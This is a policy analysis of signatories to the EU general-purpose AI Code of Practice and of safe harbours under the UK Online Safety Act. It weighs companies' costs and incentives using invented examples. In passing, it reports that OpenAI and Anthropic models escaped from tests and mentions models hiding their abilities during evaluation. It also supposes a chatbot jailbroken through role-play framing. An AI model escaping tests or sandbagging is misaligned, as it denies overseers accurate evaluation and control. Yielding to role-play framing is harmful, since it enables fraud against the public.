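The first list of signatories had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, Euronews reported on 1 August 2025. By April 2026, the European Commission listed 28, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. In September, it listed 21, again plus xAI. Eight small organisations, such as Lawise and Humane Technology, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had joined.

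The Commission's list doesn't include reasons for the departures. Some of the eight may have withdrawn, or concluded that they don't provide a general-purpose model. The list may also be incomplete, because the Commission publishes only the names of signatories that agree to be named.

Soon after the code was published, Farrell and Emborg (2025) noted that the signatories included most of the companies building the most advanced models, with Meta and companies based in China as the main exceptions. As of September 2026, the large developers that signed were all still signatories, and the main exceptions were the same.

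A company may sign the code without liking it. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google called the final text better than the early drafts but remained concerned that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. It apparently preferred signing to defending its own method of compliance.

The decision is usually easier for a small company. If its models pose no systemic risk, it needs only the two short chapters on transparency and copyright. It may also sign the safety and security chapter, but it must then specify which models it will apply the measures to.

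### xAI's partial signature, and whether the code is one document or three

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes the company's statement that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach.

xAI did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters, so it avoided their specific measures but must still meet the legal duties behind them. It probably avoided little work on transparency, because the Act already requires much of the information in the code's documentation form. It gained more freedom on copyright, where the code prescribes specific conduct towards rights holders.

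Whether the Act allows this kind of partial signature depends on whether the code is one document or three. A provider can clearly sign one of three separate codes and ignore the others, but following a third of a single code might not be enough to demonstrate compliance with any obligation.

The evidence is mixed on whether a provider can sign only part of the code. Each chapter and the form that companies sign refer to "this Code of Practice" in the singular. But the Commission published the chapters as separate documents with separate authors, and each covers different duties. The Act expressly lets providers without systemic-risk models follow the code only for their Article 53 duties. This might suggest that other partial signatures are invalid, since the legislature would hardly have needed to mention this case if providers could always choose which parts to sign.

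The Commission takes the more permissive view of signing only some chapters. Under its guidelines, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the code's benefits "in that respect", which implies that it keeps the rest. The law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright concludes that there are in practice three codes, and doubts that the validity of signing only some chapters will reach the Court of Justice. A company that has signed one chapter has no reason to argue that its signature is invalid, and the Commission has already accepted the signature.

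During the drafting, *The AI Act's GPAI Code* proposed separate codes on the grounds that drafters could finish the less controversial parts sooner and update each one independently. Separate codes also let a company drop whichever chapter would change its behaviour most, as xAI appears to have done with copyright. The Commission evidently prefers that to losing the signature altogether.

### Meta's refusal

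Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, as saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan also objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

Meta's complaint about uncertainty is hard to accept as a reason for refusing to sign, because without the code the company has only the Act's broader wording to go by. Its complaint that the code goes beyond the Act has more substance. The Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations, but the code contains details that the Act doesn't, such as free access for independent evaluators after a model's release. A company that signs takes on those details voluntarily.

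Meta could have signed only some of the code's three chapters, because the Commission had already clarified that signatories could opt out of individual ones (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025). It refused all three, so its objection was probably not limited to one subject.

Meta's refusal to sign matters more now that the company again claims to compete with the leading developers. Constantin (2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*) reports that in October Meta released Muse Wonder, which the company says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights. Constantin notes that a genuinely open release would exempt a company from some of the documentation it must otherwise give the AI Office.

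That exemption probably won't help Meta with Muse Wonder. It doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, and if Muse Wonder really matches its best competitors, it almost certainly falls in that category. Meta would then have to meet every obligation in Articles 53 and 55, whether or not it published the weights. For a smaller model to qualify, its licence must also be free of certain restrictions. The guidelines rule out, for example, a licence that requires large companies to get separate permission once their user numbers pass a threshold.

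### Chinese developers

Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and the other major Chinese developers do not appear on the Commission's list of signatories. They have the same duties as any other developer if they place their models on the EU market.

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which can reduce what they lose by refusing to sign. The provider of a free and open-source model that poses no systemic risk doesn't have to write technical documentation, prepare information for businesses that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Such a provider gains little from the code's transparency chapter, so the remaining advantage of signing is on copyright.

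The most capable Chinese models get no such exemption, but a developer with few assets or customers in the EU has less to fear from refusing to sign than Meta, which has a large European business. The Commission may struggle to collect a fine from such a developer, and a request to withdraw a model cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Some of the burden could fall on European companies instead. A business that heavily modifies an existing model can become the provider of the new version. According to Farrell and Emborg, the Commission presumes this once the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original poses systemic risk, the business also takes on the systemic-risk duties and could itself sign the code. Most businesses that adapt a model use far less compute than this threshold.

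### Why so many signed the labelling code

The EU's newer code on marking and labelling AI-generated content has many more signatories. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported more than 180 by the end of July, and the European Commission counted 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers of AI systems and 219 the section for organisations that use them, so 56 had signed both.

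Many more organisations are eligible to sign the labelling code than the earlier code, so the difference in signatory numbers doesn't show that the labelling code is ten times as attractive. Only companies that provide general-purpose models have a use for the earlier code. The labelling code's signatories include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and many small marketing agencies.

Meta's signature is better evidence because Meta could have signed either code. It joined the section for providers. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, suggests that Meta had opposed European rules on ideological grounds but evidently became convinced that the European scheme was intelligent.

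Meta may also have signed the labelling code simply because it involves less work and saves more trouble. Marking generated images is a narrower task than managing systemic risk, and it doesn't require a company to send the AI Office a report on its most advanced model. The labelling code may also save more trouble because the Commission advertises it as a way to show compliance whichever authority is responsible, whereas for general-purpose models Meta has to persuade only the Commission. Meta's signature therefore suggests that it judges each code by its burdens and benefits, and doesn't show that it has changed its mind about the general-purpose code.

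### When does signing pay?

Suppose Corvane, the developer from the earlier examples, has not yet signed the code and has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of that, or €600 million. All the other numbers in this example are invented, because the Commission has not yet fined any model provider.

- If Corvane refuses to sign, it spends €6 million a year on a gap analysis, reports and extra information requests.
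- An investigation costs it €10 million in lawyers and staff time, and 40 per cent of investigations end in a fine.
- The fine is €150 million if Corvane has refused to sign. It is €100 million if Corvane has signed, because the Commission gives it credit for its commitments.
- If Corvane signs, the chance of an investigation in any year is 4 per cent.

On average, an investigation then costs Corvane €70 million if it has refused to sign (10 plus 40 per cent of 150) and €50 million if it has signed (10 plus 40 per cent of 100). Signing therefore costs €2 million a year in expected investigations, plus whatever Corvane spends on following the code beyond what it would have spent on complying with the Act anyway. If it would have hired outside testers without signing, for example, their fees are not a cost of signing.

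The table shows how much Corvane saves each year by signing. A minus sign means that refusing is cheaper.

| Yearly chance of an investigation if Corvane refuses | Following the code costs €5m extra | €10m extra | €15m extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | €1.8m | −€3.2m | −€8.2m |
| 10% | €6m | €1m | −€4m |
| 20% | €13m | €8m | €3m |

In the first row, refusing to sign does not make the Commission more likely to investigate Corvane. Signing still saves Corvane money if the code is cheap to follow, because it avoids the gap analysis and reduces any fine. When refusing does make an investigation more likely, signing saves money even if the code is fairly expensive to follow. The Commission can therefore make signing more attractive without changing the code by investigating non-signatories more often.

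The result also depends on the size of the fine. If the Commission fined a refuser the full €600 million and a signatory €400 million, and the chance of investigation were 10 per cent, signing would be financially worthwhile for Corvane even if the code cost an extra €24 million a year.

Losing access to the EU market could matter more than a fine. If €4 billion of Corvane's yearly sales depended on offering its model in the EU, a 30-day withdrawal would cost about €330 million in sales. Reducing the yearly chance of such a withdrawal by one percentage point would be worth €3.3 million, compared with €0.7 million for a one-point reduction in a refuser's chance of an investigation. But the Commission hasn't promised that signatories are less likely to lose market access, and its offer to help them avoid delays covered only the first year.

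### Could refusing be safer?

The calculation assumes that signing makes an investigation less likely and a fine smaller. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes companies, called "strategic non-signatories", that might assume the opposite because they expect the AI Office to begin with companies that broke formal commitments. Officials can check a signatory's specific promises more easily than they can decide what an "appropriate" safeguard would have been.

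Suppose that is right, and the chance of an investigation is 12 per cent for a signatory and 10 per cent for a refuser. Suppose also that the Commission fines a signatory €200 million for breaking its commitments. If Corvane signs, investigations would cost it an expected €10.8 million a year, while refusing would cost €13 million in total. Signing would save money only if following the code added less than €2.2 million to Corvane's costs.

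The argument has some force. A signatory that takes four days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure has clearly broken the code's two-day limit, whereas a developer that refused to sign can still argue that it reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires. Officials can also use the signatory's model reports against it.

A developer that signs the code can't be fined solely for breaking one of its commitments. If a developer refuses to sign and its safeguards fail, it can't defend itself against a charge of negligence by pointing to measures the Commission had endorsed. It also can't withhold its documents from the Commission.

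Enforcement so far doesn't clearly favour either view. The most serious inquiries concern two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the inquiries began because the companies' models escaped from tests, not because officials had compared the companies' conduct with the code. The first information requests went to more than 30 companies, which is more than the Commission has ever listed as signatories, so some recipients must have been companies that had not signed.

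A developer that refuses to sign may also avoid much of the extra scrutiny by cooperating. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and expects to use formal powers when those discussions are insufficient. Meta can take part in such discussions without signing. A signatory that answers questions badly, on the other hand, may lose the trust it gained by signing.

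Strategically refusing to sign the code became somewhat safer in July 2026, when the legislature deleted the Commission's "general validity" power. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* had described that power as the Commission's way to put pressure on developers that refused to sign.

Refusing to sign is most likely to be safer for a company whose practices differ from the code in ways officials could easily see. If Corvane had no capability tiers for harmful manipulation and didn't intend to create any, signing would give the AI Office an obvious failure to point to. If Corvane already did nearly everything in the code, signing would involve few promises it might break, and refusing would mostly create paperwork.

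### Leaving the code

The European Commission says signatories may withdraw at any time. This makes signing less risky, because Corvane could join and then leave if adherence proved too burdensome. Signing early would also let it take part in the Signatory Taskforce and hear how the AI Office interprets the code.

Leaving the code would be harder once the AI Office had begun to ask questions. Corvane would immediately need alternative adequate means of compliance, and the AI Office would already have its model reports. The Commission could still take Corvane's commitments into account when setting a fine for the period when it was a signatory, and might well treat the timing of its withdrawal as a sign that Corvane knew it was falling short.

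Signatories' right to leave also limits how far the Commission can strengthen the code. If a new version required outside testing without exceptions, some signatories might refuse to sign it and rely on their own methods. The Commission would then have to choose between a stricter code and more signatories. Ofcom has more leverage when it amends a code, because a UK provider must follow the new version to keep its safe harbour.

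### How the code becomes a yardstick for everyone

A company that refuses to sign still has to compare its practices with the code's measures in a gap analysis. Suppose Corvane refuses and tests its model Tern only with its own staff. It would have to explain why those tests are just as reliable as the independent evaluation the code calls for. It would have to do the same for its safety margin, its security against theft and every other point on which it differs, so it would go through the whole chapter, much as a signatory does.

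The law doesn't require a gap analysis. The Act requires "adequate" means of compliance, and they are adequate if they meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55, whether or not they resemble the code. The Commission's guidelines are not binding and mention the gap analysis only as an example. Corvane could instead submit an explanation built around its model's risks, without referring to the code.

In practice, Corvane would be taking a risk if it left out the comparison with the code, because the AI Office could make its own and ask about each difference. MLex reported that the Commission regards the code as the benchmark for demonstrating compliance, and officials have no other detailed description of adequate measures.

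The effect is a milder version of the reversed burden of proof in British workplace safety law. Parliament chose that rule, but the EU legislature did not adopt a similar one, so the Commission would have a weak case if it treated a difference from the code as a breach in itself. It would have to explain why Corvane's own tests failed to meet Article 55.

The gap analysis also strengthens Meta's complaint about the code's scope, because it means the code affects companies that haven't signed. If a voluntary measure goes further than the Act and the AI Office expects every provider to match it or explain why not, the measure begins to work like a general requirement. Companies that refuse to sign also have less say in how the code is interpreted, because the Signatory Taskforce is where companies discuss this with the AI Office. A company might therefore have reason to sign a code it dislikes,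 to influence the standard officials will judge it by.

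## Do safe harbours discourage safety work beyond the code?

Safe harbours can discourage safety work beyond the code. Once a UK provider has taken every relevant measure that Ofcom recommends for a duty, a further safeguard costs money and adds no protection from a finding of breach. The EU code doesn't guarantee compliance, so signatories have more legal reason to go further, but they also get less in return for following it. There is little direct evidence of how companies respond to either arrangement.

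### The incentive in numbers

In the first Corvane example, a gang got round the chatbot's safeguards by framing its requests as scenes in a play. Suppose testing for this trick would cost Corvane €200,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a large fraud from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The fine for a breach would be €6 million. All these numbers are invented.

Corvane has already taken the three measures in the code, so under a deeming rule the regulator can't win a case against it. Spending €200,000 on the extra tests wouldn't reduce its expected fine, which is already zero.

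Now suppose the code is only evidence of compliance, and the regulator wins half its cases against companies that followed it. The tests then reduce Corvane's expected fine from €300,000 a year (10 per cent × 50 per cent × €6 million) to €60,000. That saves €240,000 a year, which is more than the tests cost.

Companies have reasons besides fines to prevent harm. If a large fraud would also cost Corvane €3 million in lost customers, the tests are worth another €240,000 a year to it, which would give it reason to run them even under a deeming rule. The incentive problem is therefore worst when the victims aren't the company's customers, or when nobody traces the harm back to the company. If the victims of a large fraud would lose €20 million, the tests save them an expected €1.6 million a year, but Corvane receives none of that saving.

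### What a weaker rule costs

Corvane also has to decide whether to follow the code at all. Suppose doing so costs €500,000 a year. Corvane could instead use a method of its own that costs nothing extra, but the yearly chance of a large fraud would then be 20 per cent, and the regulator would win 60 per cent of its cases. The table shows the cost of the safeguards plus the expected fine.

| What Corvane does | Yearly chance of a large fraud | Yearly cost under a deeming rule | Yearly cost if the code is only evidence |
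|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its own cheap method | 20% | €720,000 | €720,000 |
| Follows the code | 10% | €500,000 | €800,000 |
| Follows the code and tests for role-play | 2% | €700,000 | €760,000 |

Under the deeming rule, Corvane follows the code but doesn't run the extra tests. Under the weaker rule, the extra tests would be worth the money for a company that already followed the code, but Corvane saves more by ignoring the code altogether, and a large fraud becomes twice as likely.

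If following the code cost €400,000 instead, Corvane's cheapest option under the weaker rule would be to follow the code and add the tests, for €660,000. Weakening a code's legal effect can therefore make people safer or less safe, depending largely on how much the code costs to follow.

The table leaves out the value of certainty. A small company may prefer a predictable bill of €500,000 to a modest risk of a fine that would bankrupt it. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) also argues on principle that companies should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what the law requires of them. Smith adds that users have an interest in clear rules, because how platforms comply can affect freedom of expression.

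Certainty probably matters most to small providers, the group that critics of the safe harbour think about least. Smith cites the government's estimate that the Online Safety Act would cover 25,000 providers in the UK, 80 per cent of them with fewer than ten employees. A volunteer who runs a discussion forum can work through a list of measures, but can't easily judge what a court would consider proportionate.

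A clear code also helps the regulator. Sir Ian Cheshire, who chairs Ofcom, told MPs in October that Ofcom cannot measure a company's response against a code or move on to enforcement until the code exists, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026).

### Known risks with no matching measure

Suppose Hexley, the social network with a built-in chatbot, lets users send messages that disappear after a day. Its risk assessment finds that fraudsters like this feature because the evidence is gone before their victims complain. Hexley could keep copies for investigators, or warn users when a stranger asks them for money. But suppose no measure in Ofcom's codes deals with disappearing messages. If Hexley takes every measure the codes recommend for its duty on fraud, the law treats it as complying with that duty, even if it does nothing about the risk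 it has identified.

The Online Safety Act Network, a coalition of campaigners, saw this problem in Ofcom's first draft codes. Its *Full response to Ofcom’s consultation on protecting people from illegal harms online*, sent to Ofcom in February 2024, argued that companies had "no incentive" to go beyond the codes, even when their own assessments had found other risks. It pointed out that Ofcom had singled out livestreaming, anonymity, encryption and recommender systems (which choose what each user sees) as particular risks, but that the draft measures dealt mainly with finding and removing illegal content after users had posted it.

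A year later, eleven organisations, including the NSPCC and the Internet Watch Foundation, made the same complaint about the draft code for children. They argued in a briefing, the 5Rights Foundation's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), that the 40 recommended measures didn't cover all the risks in Ofcom's own register. A risk could remain untreated until Ofcom had enough evidence to recommend a measure. They also objected that technology companies hold much of that evidence.

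Some critics fear that companies will also cut back on existing safety work. According to the Online Safety Act Network, an Ofcom official told a webinar in January 2024 that for a while some voluntary principles would "go further than we’re going to be able to go on the codes". A company that already did more than the codes recommended could therefore drop the extra work and still be protected by section 49. The Molly Rose Foundation's *A roadmap for a better online future* (2026) concludes that regulation has become "a ceiling, not a floor" for children's safety. The charity wants Parliament to abolish the safe harbour.

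Some companies shared part of this concern. Ofcom records Airbnb's argument that if the codes are too prescriptive, a provider may adopt the recommended measure to be on the safe side instead of investing in a more effective alternative. The reasoning is sound, although Airbnb would benefit from looser codes. Under section 49, a provider that replaces a listed measure with a better one gives up automatic compliance, so it is legally safer to keep the listed measures and add others.

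These arguments show that companies could do less, but not that they have. The best-known finding on results is also inconclusive. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords committee examining the Act, said in November that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect. The transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), also contains competing explanations. Sir Jeremy Wright, the former minister, suggested that harms may be growing as fast as protections. Lorna Woods pointed out that enforcement had barely begun. Wright also thought Ofcom could do more with its existing powers. If so, the regulator's caution would be at least as much to blame as the safe harbour.

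### A catch-all measure, and why Ofcom refused it

The Online Safety Act Network proposed a remedy that wouldn't need new legislation. Ofcom would add one broad measure to the codes, recommending that every service have a system for choosing proportionate safeguards against the risks identified in its own assessment, taking account of best practice and the state of the art. Hexley would then have to do something about disappearing messages to be sure of the safe harbour.

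Ofcom replied that the Act doesn't allow this, because the regulator may recommend only measures it has found proportionate. It can't assess a measure's cost or benefit without knowing what companies would do to carry it out. Ofcom also considered a recommendation to remove every risk "where proportionate" too vague to meet the Act's requirement for clear and detailed measures.

The Network had anticipated the point about clarity, arguing that a provider can understand an obligation and still have some choice about how to meet it, and that the Act's definition of a "measure" includes systems and processes. Ofcom's own practice partly supports this. Ofcom says the codes contain "general" measures, for example on tracking new kinds of illegal harm, which leave providers considerable freedom.

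Ofcom nevertheless has the stronger argument about how section 49 works. If the codes contained the Network's catch-all measure, nobody could tell whether Hexley was in the safe harbour without first deciding whether its response to disappearing messages was proportionate. The regulator would have asked the same question if there had been no safe harbour. The measure would close the gap largely by removing the certainty that Parliament meant to provide.

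Ofcom did make a smaller change, amending its governance proposals so that companies have formal arrangements for accountability, reporting and audit, including for risks that remain after they have followed the codes. Hexley's directors should therefore hear about the risk from the disappearing messages. The change doesn't require them to reduce it, though a written record that they had chosen to leave it alone might embarrass them later.

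Ofcom also pointed out that the safe harbour doesn't stop companies from taking additional measures, but the critics had complained that companies have no legal reason to take them.

Parliament could change the Act instead. The Molly Rose Foundation's *A new settlement for children’s online safety* (2026) calls for amendments that would make companies act on all the harms in their risk assessments. A company that followed the codes would still be treated as compliant for the risks they address, but it would have to justify its response to the rest. That seems more proportionate than abolishing the safe harbour, because a small forum with few unusual risks could still rely mainly on the codes.

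The amendment would also give companies a new reason not to find risks. If Hexley left disappearing messages out of its risk assessment, it would have nothing extra to do. The Molly Rose Foundation already cites evidence that social media platforms have played down the risks that suicide and self-harm content poses to children. Section 49 doesn't protect inadequate assessments, so Ofcom can penalise them, but it would first have to notice the missing risk. The amendment would therefore work only if Ofcom checked assessments closely.

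### Building the codes in stages

Ofcom's main defence is that it will expand the codes over time. It published the first ones in December 2024 largely as proposed, because the safety duties couldn't take effect until codes were in force. Consulting on more measures would have left users without any of the protections in the meantime. Ofcom accepted that publishing as quickly as possible meant the codes would be less far-reaching than they could have been.

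Ofcom has since added to its codes several times. In June 2026 it submitted amendments to the codes for user-to-user services, according to DSIT's *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* (2026). Another change that year recommended hash matching for intimate images shared without the subject's consent. The UK government said this also covers smaller services if their risk is high enough.

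The largest expansion began on 16 November 2026, when Ofcom submitted amendments to four codes and the new code on proactive technology. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists the four as two codes on illegal content and two on protecting children, with one of each for user-to-user services and one of each for search services.

Besides the measures on child abuse images and on banning users who share them, Murray told Parliament that the package recommends that providers:

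- use hash matching to find known terrorist material
- take action to remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds
- use highly effective age checks to decide which accounts get protection from grooming, unless they protect every account
- have proportionate and effective policies for penalising users who share illegal content or content harmful to children

The measure on recommender feeds answers part of the campaigners' complaint because it concerns how a service distributes content as well as how it removes it. Murray wrote that the measure will protect children from suspected illegal content while the service assesses it. But the measure covers only illegal content, so it wouldn't address a lawful feed designed to keep a child watching all night.

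The new code may also affect Stowell, the file-sharing site from the earlier example, whose software missed an abuse image that wasn't in any database. Section 49 protected the site in that case. If the new measure applies to services like Stowell, the site will have to look for previously unidentified images to keep its automatic compliance.

Ofcom announced in December 2024 that it would consult on banning users who share child abuse images, and the measure should take effect 26 months after that announcement. Until then, a provider that takes the measures already in the codes can rely on section 49 even if it does not ban such users.

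Updates to a code raise the ceiling on safety work without removing it, and can even give a company a reason to wait. Suppose Stowell had bought a tool for recognising new abuse images in 2025. If the final code then recommended a standard that the tool couldn't meet, Stowell would have had to buy another. A competitor that did nothing until 2027 would have paid for only one. Ofcom can reduce this problem by publishing detailed drafts early, since a company that knows what the code is likely to recommend takes less risk by acting early.

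### How the EU code avoids a fixed ceiling, and where it doesn't

The EU code contains something close to the measure that Ofcom refused. Signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and use "state-of-the-art" methods. If Corvane discovers a new danger in its model Tern, it must assess the danger and, if it is systemic, deal with it, even if the code has no matching measure.

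The Commission could also argue that Corvane should have done more than the code requires. Corvane's expected fine is therefore above zero, and adding safeguards can lower it.

How much lower depends on how the AI Office behaves. If officials checked only whether signatories adhered to the code, which is the Commission's stated focus, Corvane would have almost no chance of being fined for a risk outside the code, and little more reason to go beyond it than a company under a deeming rule. The Commission could avoid this by occasionally asking signatories about risks the code doesn't mention.

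Where the code uses fixed numbers, it can still discourage companies from doing more. The security measures, for instance, describe attackers with up to €1 million to spend. If Corvane protected Tern against a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more, it would get no more credit under those measures than a company that planned only for the €1 million attacker. The reference to the state of the art leaves more room for improvement, but it can discourage companies from sharing what they learn. Suppose Corvane invents a better way to detect a model that hides its abilities during tests. If it publishes the method and other developers accept it as the best available, every developer will be expected to match it, and Corvane can't later drop it to save money. Corvane might welcome that, because its competitors would have to catch up. It might also keep the method to itself, or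 decide that the industry would be better off if nobody raised the standard. There are only a dozen or so developers at the frontier, so they could reach an unspoken understanding not to raise it.

The Commission should therefore be wary of judging the state of the art only by what the leading companies do. Independent evaluators and its own scientific panel could tell it about better methods that no company has adopted.

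### Can either cycle keep pace with frontier models?

The AI Office has promised to review the EU code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. The European Commission has not ruled out a faster procedure, but existing signatories would have to sign any new version again.

The Commission's published answers leave it unclear whether a company that declines the new version could keep relying on the old one. The company could argue that the Commission had assessed the old version as adequate and never withdrawn that assessment. The Commission could respond by reassessing the old version, but until it did, the EU might have two groups of signatories following different versions of the code.

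Two years is a long time in frontier AI development. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026) reports that Ofcom's latest package will have taken nearly that long, and that the Act won't be fully in force until mid-2027.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 researchers publish a cheap new way to make AI models help with fraud. Corvane, as a signatory of the EU code, would have to consider whether the technique affected any systemic risk it was assessing, without waiting for an amendment to the code. Suppose also that a UK chatbot company is covered by a future Ofcom code with a fixed list of tests and a deeming rule. If Ofcom proposed a new test that day and moved at the pace of its latest package, the test would take effect in November 2028. Until then, the company could ignore the technique and still comply.

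On paper, the EU approach adapts much faster, but its speed depends on Corvane's judgement. If Corvane wrongly decided the technique didn't matter, nobody might notice until the AI Office read Corvane's next model report. The UK approach is slower, but once Ofcom has added a test, it can check fairly easily whether a company has run it.

If Ofcom writes codes for AI, it may end up closer to the EU approach. It has said that the more a technology is changing, the less likely it is to recommend specific measures, so for chatbots it would presumably choose general ones, such as testing against "current" methods of misuse. A company would then have less room to ignore a new method, because Ofcom could argue that the company had not taken the measure properly, but it would also be less certain of its protection. The wording of a code can therefore matter as much as its legal effect. A rule that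 deems a company compliant for taking a vague measure may discourage further safety work less than one that treats a precise measure only as evidence of compliance, if the regulator never looks beyond the precise measure.

Making amendments easier would help, but the steps that cause the delays have a purpose. In evidence that Smith quotes, Ofcom told the Lords committee that it has to consult, base its decisions on robust evidence and take account of human rights law. Smith regards such safeguards as a normal condition of giving a regulator broad powers, and fears that the law will swing repeatedly between flexibility and prescription. If Ofcom could rewrite a code in a month, the code would keep up with the technology better, but companies would find it harder to plan, and the public would have less chance to object to a measure such as scanning people's files.

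Guidance is quicker to issue than a new code, but a UK provider that ignored it could still rely on section 49 for protection. For fast-changing risks, a set of test prompts that experts keep up to date, like the one suggested for a chatbot code, would work better because a provider would have to use the latest version to stay protected.

### Evidence from older safe harbours

The closest precedent for section 49 is the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which restricts how websites and apps collect data from children under 13. The law treats a company as compliant if it follows self-regulatory guidelines approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Private organisations write the guidelines, charge companies to join their programmes and check that members follow the rules. The FTC has approved only a handful of these programmes.

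Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *“Won’t Somebody Think of the Children?”*, ran 5,855 popular free children's apps on modified Android phones and recorded what data the apps sent and to whom. A majority were potentially breaking the law, mostly because of other companies' software that the developers had built in. Potential violations were also common among apps from developers that belonged to an approved safe harbour programme. The study is much stronger for recording actual behaviour instead of relying on privacy policies, but it couldn't show what the same developers would have done without a safe harbour.

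The programmes' own checks were sometimes poor. TRUSTe ran one of the programmes alongside a general privacy seal, and in 2014 the FTC accused it of skipping more than 1,000 annual reviews of companies it had certified. *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications* (Edelman, 2011) compared websites carrying TRUSTe's general seal with independent safety ratings. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Edelman attributed this to lax certification appealing most to companies that need to look better than they are.

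In a second American example, companies could certify themselves, from 2000, as following a set of privacy principles, and the EU would then treat them as protecting European data adequately. Connolly (2008), in *The US Safe Harbor*, checked the public list and members' privacy policies and found that only 348 of 1,109 current members met even the basic requirements for handling complaints. The Court of Justice struck down the arrangement in 2015, in a case about US surveillance.

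The EU's privacy law has allowed codes of conduct since 2018, but regulators approved the first two EU-wide codes, both for cloud services, only in 2021. Companies that join must normally accept monitoring by an accredited body, and in return they can use the code only as one element in showing that they comply. Based on the second Corvane example, we would expect slow take-up when a code is expensive and its legal benefit small. The EU's AI code attracted signatories much faster, so weak legal protection doesn't necessarily keep companies away.

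These precedents are better evidence about oversight than about whether safe harbours discourage work beyond the code. All three studies measured whether companies met a minimum, and none measured whether companies had dropped protections beyond it. The main risk they identify is that nobody checks companies' claims of compliance. That risk applies to the EU code, because signatories assess themselves and choose many of their own outside evaluators, who may want to be hired again. It applies less to the UK, where Ofcom enforces the codes itself and doesn't depend on a programme funded by its members.

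AI developers are also harder to study from outside. Researchers could watch a children's app send data to an advertiser, but a developer decides internally which dangerous abilities to test for before a release. Ofcom and the AI Office are better placed to study the ceiling effect because both can demand information. They could ask which safeguards a company had before a code took effect, which ones it has dropped since, and why.
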